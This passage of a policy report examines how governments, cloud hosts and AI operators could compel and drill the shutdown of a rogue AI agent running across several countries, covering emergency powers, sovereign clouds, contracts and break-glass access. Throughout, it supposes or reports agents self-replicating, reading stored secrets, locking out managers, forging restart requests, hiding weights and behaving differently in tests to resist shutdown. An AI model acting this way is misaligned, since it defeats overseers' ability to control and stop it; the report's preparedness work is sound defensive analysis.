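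National law may be faster. Police in the German state of Hesse, which includes Frankfurt, have a general power to take any measures necessary against a specific danger to public safety. If the danger is serious and immediate, they can direct the measures at someone who did not cause it, such as a data centre's owner, and they don't always need a judge's approval first. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency can order large telecommunications companies to redirect malicious traffic. Nobody has tried either power on an AI deployment, but together they give German officials more legal authority than Colgan and colleagues found in American law.

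### Britain

British ministers already have a very broad emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make regulations that ban activities or allow the confiscation and destruction of property. The emergency has to threaten serious damage, for example by disrupting energy supplies or communications, and existing laws have to be inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so ministers seem very unlikely to use it to switch off one company's replicas early in an incident.

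Ministers want narrower powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would apply the country's cybersecurity rules to data centres that provide services in the UK, even if the companies that run them are established abroad. As introduced, it covers most sites with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, enough for roughly 700 modern accelerators. It would therefore cover many sites below the 50-megawatt threshold in the draft American grid rules.

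The government's October clause extends the bill to AI developers. Smith explains how the clause could apply to a company with no British office. If a British energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a "critical supplier". Officials could then require the developer to test the model, and ministers could sanction a developer that refused. The clause could also cover a developer whose open-weight model someone else had built into a product.

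Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. More regulation could make this worse. The argument for the clause is that a foreign developer may hold the logs and tools British responders need, and they can't wait for the developer to volunteer them. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by the minister for AI a week before the government tabled the clause, says Britain cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks.

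Enforcing the clause abroad would be difficult, because Britain can collect a fine only from a company with assets it can reach. It could act more effectively through a supplier's British customers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments from August that would let a senior minister order data centres and other essential companies to restrict their use of a supplier's products or disable equipment already installed. The government adapted the power from the one it used to remove Huawei equipment from phone networks, and intends it for suppliers with ties to hostile states.

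As worded, though, the power might let a minister make a London data centre stop running a particular developer's model. This would be the closest thing in the bill to a shutdown order. Ministers could skip consultation on national security grounds, which would save time. They could also keep the supplier's name secret and forbid the data centre from discussing the order, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a minister had used the power fairly.

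Britain has not settled on a dedicated shutdown power. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Narayan did not mention such a power in the October statement, but promised a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually handle.

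The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords will consider the latest changes on 7 December. For now, the quickest way to compel a shutdown in Britain is probably a High Court injunction, which a duty judge can grant at night without hearing the other side.

### China

China's binding rules deal mostly with what a model produces. Under measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and must restrict or suspend users who break the law. For serious violations, regulators can order the company to suspend the whole service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked inside China, but this leaves the foreign machines running.

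Chinese guidance comes closer to providing for an emergency stop. In September 2025, a national standards committee and China's computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which treats loss of control as a serious risk. It recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems and that developers prepare "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The framework is voluntary, so it gives regulators no power to order a stop.

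Chinese officials would probably hear about an incident sooner than officials elsewhere. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have had four. The British bill would allow 24 hours for a first notification, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. With an early warning and wide control over domestic companies, China could plausibly stop replicas on its own territory faster than the United States. Getting China to act on a foreign government's word, or a foreign government to act on China's, would be difficult because neither side would readily hand over the evidence.

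### Why evidence treaties do not stop machines

Governments have spent decades making it easier to investigate crime across borders, but most of the resulting arrangements are for sharing evidence and may be of little help in a shutdown. Under the main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, one country can ask another to preserve data before it is deleted, to search for it and to hand it over. Member countries keep contact points open at all hours.

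Under the EU's e-evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can demand data directly from a company in another, without going through that country's government. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or to critical infrastructure. The American CLOUD Act similarly requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad.

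Such data would help with the third step of a shutdown, finding every replica. An emergency order could reveal who rented a suspicious server and which other accounts they paid for, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to switch the server off. At the pace of Palisade's experiment, a model could also make eight more copies in a chain during the eight hours the company might take to look up the first account.

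The Budapest Convention requires each member to give its own authorities the power to remove or block access to data on computers they have searched, and members can ask one another to search for and secure data. A country could therefore ask another to block access to an AI system's weights. The other country would have to agree, apply its own law and find a suspected crime. Countries that have not joined the convention, including China, are not bound by it.

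Civil orders are even harder to enforce abroad. An American restraining order has no direct force in a London data centre. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, which Britain has joined, excludes interim measures. Even inside the EU, other member states need not enforce an emergency order that a court made without hearing the defendant, unless the defendant received the order before enforcement. If the defendant's AI agent reads the defendant's mail, this notice would defeat the order's purpose by warning the agent.

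The most effective way to reach machines abroad is through an order to a company that controls them. If an American court orders an American cloud company to suspend a customer everywhere, the company can do so in Frankfurt as easily as in Virginia. The June order also worked this way. A letter to one company cut off access to two models worldwide.

### Clouds built to keep running without the parent company

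Many Europeans want to limit how far American orders can reach. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Two months later Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days. CEPA says the Anthropic order, which did not involve sanctions, also angered Europeans.

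Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" clouds. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It has its own sign-in and billing systems, a German parent company and staff who live in the EU. AWS designed it to keep running indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and staff in Europe have access to a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

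In April 2025, Microsoft said that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously" contest the order in court. It offered to write this promise into its contracts with European governments, and it keeps backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could take over if it lost the case.

These arrangements apply static stability, the principle of keeping machines running when their controls fail, to companies and governments. They are justified because a hospital in Munich should not lose its records over a dispute between the United States and the European Union, and because a foreign president has less reason to threaten an order that he or she knows will fail. Kelly reports a similar argument in Britain, that a kill switch solves only half of the national security problem while companies still depend on foreign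 technology.

The drawback of sovereign clouds is that an order to the parent company may no longer stop every replica. A sovereign cloud has its own control plane, staff and lawyers, so responders have one more host to persuade. If the cloud's staff suspect that a genuine emergency is a political pretext, they may keep the agent running for days while a court decides.

Sovereign clouds obstruct a worldwide shutdown less than they appear to. Microsoft's promise concerns orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, not requests to suspend one customer whose agent is attacking hospitals. A sovereign cloud can suspend that customer under its own contract, and German police can order it to. Local control could help, because an agent that had taken over the parent company's systems might not be able to reach the European ones. But sovereign clouds do make a worldwide shutdown harder unless a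 local official can quickly check a foreign warning and issue a local order.

### One deployment in Virginia, Frankfurt, London and Singapore

Suppose an American company runs an agent at four sites. The company rents machines from a large American cloud in Virginia, a German-owned sovereign cloud in Frankfurt and a local cloud in Singapore, and it owns the machines it keeps in a British company's colocation building in London. At 5 pm in Virginia on a Friday in June, investigators discover that the agent is breaking into hospital computer systems. It is 10 pm in London, 11 pm in Frankfurt and 5 am on Saturday in Singapore.

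If the company is willing to act, the law hardly matters, because the company can terminate the machines on three clouds and phone the London site to have the power cut. But suppose its managers insist the evidence is wrong and refuse.

| Site | Host's voluntary step | Quickest compulsory order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Suspend the account as a security risk | Restraining order from a federal judge | A victim or the government has to bring a case |
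| Frankfurt | Suspend the account | Police order to avert a danger | Untested on AI; the host may contest it |
| London | Cut power if its contract allows | High Court injunction | A claimant needs British lawyers and evidence that night |
| Singapore | Suspend the account | Minister's direction under the Cybersecurity Act | The threat has to affect Singapore |

Singapore has the clearest power of the four. Under its Cybersecurity Act of 2018, a minister can direct any person or organisation to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to an essential service, national security, public safety or foreign relations, among other things. If the agent is attacking only American hospitals, the minister might rely on the threat to Singapore's foreign relations.

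The hosts might all act voluntarily once investigators showed them convincing evidence. If they wanted the protection of a legal order, someone would have to present the same evidence to four authorities, under four legal tests, before Saturday morning in Virginia. Even if each authority had a 90 per cent chance of issuing an order that its host obeyed by then, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of stopping all four sites would be about 66 per cent.

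An American judge could improve those odds by ordering the company itself to stop the agent everywhere. Managers who refused would face fines or jail for contempt, and most would give in. But if the agent has locked the managers out of their accounts, they can't carry out the order, and it doesn't bind the hosts in Frankfurt, London and Singapore. The company's best move would then be to ask each host in writing to suspend the company's account. A host is likely to act faster on a customer's request than on a foreign court's order, if it can be sure that the request comes from the customer.

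Orders can also conflict. A German clinic that relies on the Frankfurt replicas could ask a local court to keep them running, as Nayara did in Delhi. If the court agreed, the German host would have a court order to continue and an American warning to stop, and it would follow the court order.

Governments could test how well existing law works by rehearsing this case. Lawyers would present one realistic file of evidence to duty judges, police and officials in the four places, late on a Friday and without notice, and record how long each took to draft an order. Each host's legal department would say whether it would have obeyed. If all four hosts would have had a valid order within about three hours, governments would need better contacts more than new powers. If one of the four officials concluded that no law applied, or the hosts said they would have waited until Monday for advice, the case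 for new legislation would be much stronger, and the legislation would need to cover the hosts as well as the developer.

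## Preparation: inventories, contracts and drills

Much of the delay in a shutdown comes from questions people could have settled earlier, such as who may give the order, where the replicas are and whom to phone at each host. People who trust existing controls would leave this work to companies, while supporters of a legal duty want governments to require it. Those who doubt that anyone can stop a spreading system question whether preparation would help at all against an agent that resists. The three groups disagree about how much time preparation saves and whether anyone can measure that before an emergency.

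| Preparation | Who does it | Steps it speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Live inventory | Operator | Detect, find, verify |
| Named people who may order a stop, with written triggers | Operator | Decide |
| Break-glass (emergency) access | Operator | Reach, stop |
| Agreed order for stopping dependent services | Operator | Decide, stop |
| Contract terms and contacts | Operator and provider | Reach, stop |
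| Independent power and network readings | Provider | Verify |
| Two-person approval of restarts | Operator and provider | Keep stopped |
| Shared thresholds and contact lists | Governments | Decide, reach |

### What an operator can prepare

A useful inventory lists every file of weights, replica, account and credential, and records who owns each one and what command to run or number to call to stop it. It has to include old checkpoints, since OpenAI overlooked one in July. If 2 per cent of entries go out of date each week and staff correct the list once a quarter, about 12 per cent will be wrong on average. To keep the list current, software can compare it every day with bills, sign-in records and the orchestrators' counts. An account that appears on a bill but not in the inventory may be the first sign that an agent has opened an account. Responders also need a recent copy offline, where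 an agent can't delete its own entry.

The people who can order a stop need written triggers as well as authority. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) recommends using observable signals as triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and naming a decision-maker and deputy for each level of alert. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology) offers a scale of five warning levels, starting at zero for normal operation. A company could attach an action to each level, so that the person on call only has to judge which level applies.

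Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, is a set of emergency accounts that bypass the usual sign-in. Microsoft advises its customers to keep at least two, to raise an alert whenever anyone uses one, and to test them at least every 90 days. An AI operator also has to keep them away from its own agents. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in July, so a password in the company's ordinary secret store would be a poor choice. A safer procedure would work like this:

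1. Two people open a safe that holds hardware keys and printed instructions. A second site has a duplicate set.
2. They sign in from a laptop that the company's normal management software doesn't control and that has no AI assistant installed.
3. They run the stop sequence described earlier, using commands that colleagues wrote and tested beforehand.
4. Every sign-in alerts the whole response team, so a thief could not use the keys quietly.
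5. Afterwards, staff replace the keys.

The operator also has to decide in what order to stop the services that depend on the model. Agents with powerful credentials and no customers can go first. Services with a backup come next, and those that need a handover, such as a hospital's assistant, go last, with a fixed deadline. The responders' own tools belong on the list too. If the software that sorts their alerts calls the model they are about to stop, they need to switch it to another model first.

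*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. It separates the jobs of companies that use a model from those of companies that provide it. A company using the model might disable an affected application, while a provider might isolate the servers that answer requests, return to an earlier checkpoint or freeze the systems that customers use to retrain models. A playbook written only for providers would leave out disabling the application.

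### What to put in a contract with a host

The standard cloud terms described earlier allow a host to suspend a customer but don't require it to. Negotiated contracts between AI developers and their hosts are mostly confidential, so the best public examples of stronger terms come from other fields.

ICANN's standard contract requires domain registrars to monitor a phone number and email address around the clock for reports from the authorities of illegal activity. Someone with the power to act must review each well-founded report within 24 hours. The requirement that the reviewer have the power to act is worth copying for AI hosts, though they would need to respond within minutes.

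The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. This avoids negotiating a fee during an emergency. The law doesn't require AI developers to have such a clause, but they could ask their own suppliers for one.

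American law already requires providers to preserve a customer's records as evidence for 90 days when the government asks. A contract could give the operator a similar right and require the host to copy the memory of a few replicas before it stops the rest.

American copyright law handles mistaken removals in a way that could work for AI shutdowns. A website that removes material in good faith after a complaint is generally protected from claims over the removal, provided it follows the rules for restoring material when the user objects. A person who knowingly makes a false complaint can owe damages. An AI contract could similarly protect a host that obeys a properly verified shutdown request and make the operator pay for mistakes. Because the contract can't bind the host's other customers, the host would need matching terms with them.

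The central term would be a duty to stop, which might require the host to cut the listed machines' network access within 10 minutes of a verified request, end all computation within 45 minutes and send a power reading as proof. Verifying requests is the hard part, because an agent that has taken over the operator's email could send false ones, and an agent that can imitate voices could phone. The host should call back on a number it already holds and ask for a code from a printed list. Restarting should be harder than stopping and require codes from two people, because an agent trying to avoid shutdown would be more likely to forge a request to restart than a request to stop.

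### What officials learned from rehearsals

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation protocols, train on them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

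Officials have found similar gaps in exercises. RAND held its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. Participants spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

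Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of what to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers entire industries. They also disagreed about the response until they knew who had attacked, because mobilising against China would rule out the Chinese cooperation needed to stop a rogue AI. But they found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those steps don't have to wait for an investigation, so governments could authorise them in advance.

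*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar sessions with German, Dutch and French officials. Fifteen to twenty people at each session played cabinet members while criminals misused FlowGPT, a fictional model that their government had funded. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and found international negotiations too slow.

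The seven sessions are fairly good evidence that governments lack thresholds and lists, because officials from four countries ran into similar problems. However, RAND researchers helped design both sets of exercises, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. The players also only talked and sent no commands to machines, so the sessions provide very little evidence about whether an order would arrive or work.

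Formal commitments to prepare are still limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50 per cent for its escalation procedures. The company had promised to run exercises for incidents such as an attack on its model weights, but most of the procedures were still only planned. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The Governor of California has ordered agencies to speed up a new law on independent organisations that assess AI systems. Those organisations could witness shutdown drills, which would give a specific meaning to the "verified" protocols in the state's November plan.

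Chatham House recommends that governments prepare agreements in advance for particular kinds of cross-border incidents, so that they don't have to wait for a comprehensive treaty. A one-page agreement on how a British official should confirm a warning that arrives from Germany at night would be a useful start.

### Containing a system before clearing it out

Gruetzemacher's framework for loss-of-control incidents divides the response into containment, which takes away the computers, networks or power that a system needs, and threat neutralisation, which removes the system itself. Under this framework, responders should neutralise the threat before restoring the machines, because restoring them earlier "resets the clock".

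In one of the paper's examples, an agent splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that containment is easing, the program restarts the agent. The example is speculative, and a large model split like this would run very slowly. But even an ordinary scheduled job could restart a model from a forgotten backup. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing machines back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and keeping them there until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

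For accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another too quickly, the framework also recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset easily. For an adversarial system, it recommends escalating measures, each of which stays in place until responders have checked that it worked. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of measure into three classes: those that disrupt no more than a single data centre, those that restrict networks or whole cloud regions, and those that shut down critical infrastructure such as power.

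Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. OpenAI treated the July outage mainly as a server fault, restarted within two days and gave its agents a second chance. Mistaking an adversary for an accident is more harmful than the reverse, so it seems wise to stop systems automatically, as for an accident, but to restart them only after the checks needed to rule out an adversary.

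### How to drill a shutdown

Bureau of AI advises companies to record how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks. They should then talk through an emergency before trying a live drill. Cloud engineers already stop machines on purpose. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, terminates them at random to check that the service survives. A shutdown drill checks the opposite, that nothing survives, and it could run as follows:

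1. Choose some replicas from every cluster, a cluster being a group of machines that one orchestrator manages. If one cluster in 40 has a broken control, a test of ten random clusters has a 75 per cent chance of missing it.
2. Give the order without warning, at an awkward hour, through the people and accounts that a real emergency would involve.
3. Measure the time until the last replica stops. If 399 replicas stop in 5 minutes and one takes 9 hours, the average is a reassuring 6 minutes.
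4. Hunt for survivors and unlisted replicas with two teams that don't share their results.
5. Record false stops, meaning everything that went down but should have stayed up, and how long each took to recover.
6. Try to restart a stopped replica with ordinary permissions. The attempt should fail.

Two teams searching for replicas are better than one because the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 replicas, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found three-quarters of the first team's 20, so its 18 are probably about three-quarters of the total, which would be 24. The teams found 23 between them, so about one is still missing. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, tends to underestimate the total when some replicas are harder to find than others.

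Stopping every replica in a sample also doesn't show that a shutdown would stop every replica in the full deployment. If all 400 replicas in a drill stop, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400 (at 95 per cent confidence), which would leave up to 75 running in a deployment of 10,000. Twelve perfect monthly drills would lower that figure to about six, if the software didn't change in between.

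### An example with 40 clusters

Suppose an operator runs a model on 40 clusters in four countries. It rents 36 of them from three cloud providers in three countries. A third-party host, a smaller company in the fourth country, runs the other four on its own machines, and the operator has no access to them. An alert goes off on a Friday night, when the host's office is closed.

All the times below are assumptions, though 30 minutes for the decision is OpenAI's new limit and 15 minutes for the clouds comes from the earlier estimate for a prepared operator. The steps run one after another, except that the clouds and the host stop their clusters at the same time. The last two columns give the total time if the operator makes only the preparation in that row, and if it makes all the others but not that one.

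| Step and preparation | Unprepared | Prepared | Total with only this | Total with all but this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: named people | 4 h | 30 min | 46.5 h | 6 h |
| Find: live inventory | 10 h | 15 min | 40.25 h | 12.25 h |
| Stop 36 cloud clusters: break-glass access | 2 h | 15 min | 50 h | 3.75 h |
| Stop 4 clusters at the host: contract | 24 h | 45 min | 28 h | 25.75 h |
| Verify: agreed power readings | 12 h | 1 h | 39 h | 13.5 h |

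The unprepared operator needs 4 + 10 + 24 + 12 = 50 hours, and the fully prepared one needs 2.5. The contract with the host saves the most time, 22 hours on its own, even though the host has only a tenth of the clusters. Break-glass access saves nothing by itself, because everyone still has to wait for the host. If the host would have answered in less than 13 hours without a contract, agreed power readings would save more time than the contract.

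The ranking changes if the harm depends on how many replicas are running. Without preparation, the clusters run for a combined 728 hours after the alert, compared with 42 with full preparation. The inventory accounts for 390 of the hours saved and the contract for only 93, because the inventory lets responders stop all 40 clusters sooner. An operator should therefore start with the inventory if its main worry is thousands of replicas giving customers dangerous answers, and with the contract if its main worry is that one surviving replica will start others.

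### Cost, and drills without an opponent

The computing cost of a drill is small. If each replica uses eight accelerators at $2 an hour each, stopping 400 replicas for an hour wastes $6,400. Staff cost more. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, or $1.5 million a year if each costs $300,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but a small host might not be able to, so the developer may have to pay for it. The developer could also move the four clusters to one of its existing clouds, which would save as much time in the example as the contract does.

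Full drills are harder to justify. A company that earns $100 million a day would lose more than $4 million in an hour-long shutdown, and its customers would lose service. It could keep most of the benefit by testing samples often and the whole deployment rarely, perhaps when it is already moving customers to a new model.

A more serious objection is that drills can create false confidence. In an ordinary drill, no replicas are hidden, the logs are accurate and nobody interferes with the commands. Colgan and colleagues expect a capable system to undermine several of these conditions at once. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, so a system that resists a real shutdown might stop when told to in a drill. Drill reports can also help a system resist shutdown if agents can read them or if they end up in a later model's training data.

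The EU's resilience law for financial firms offers a partial model. It requires the most important firms to let hired attackers test their live systems at least every three years, normally without telling the staff who defend those systems. An AI operator could give a similar team the same access as its agents and ask the team to keep one replica running through a shutdown. Running the same drill with and without the attackers would show how far to trust the ordinary result. If the operator in the example took two and a half hours to stop everything without attackers but 20 hours with them, its emergency plan should assume 20 hours.
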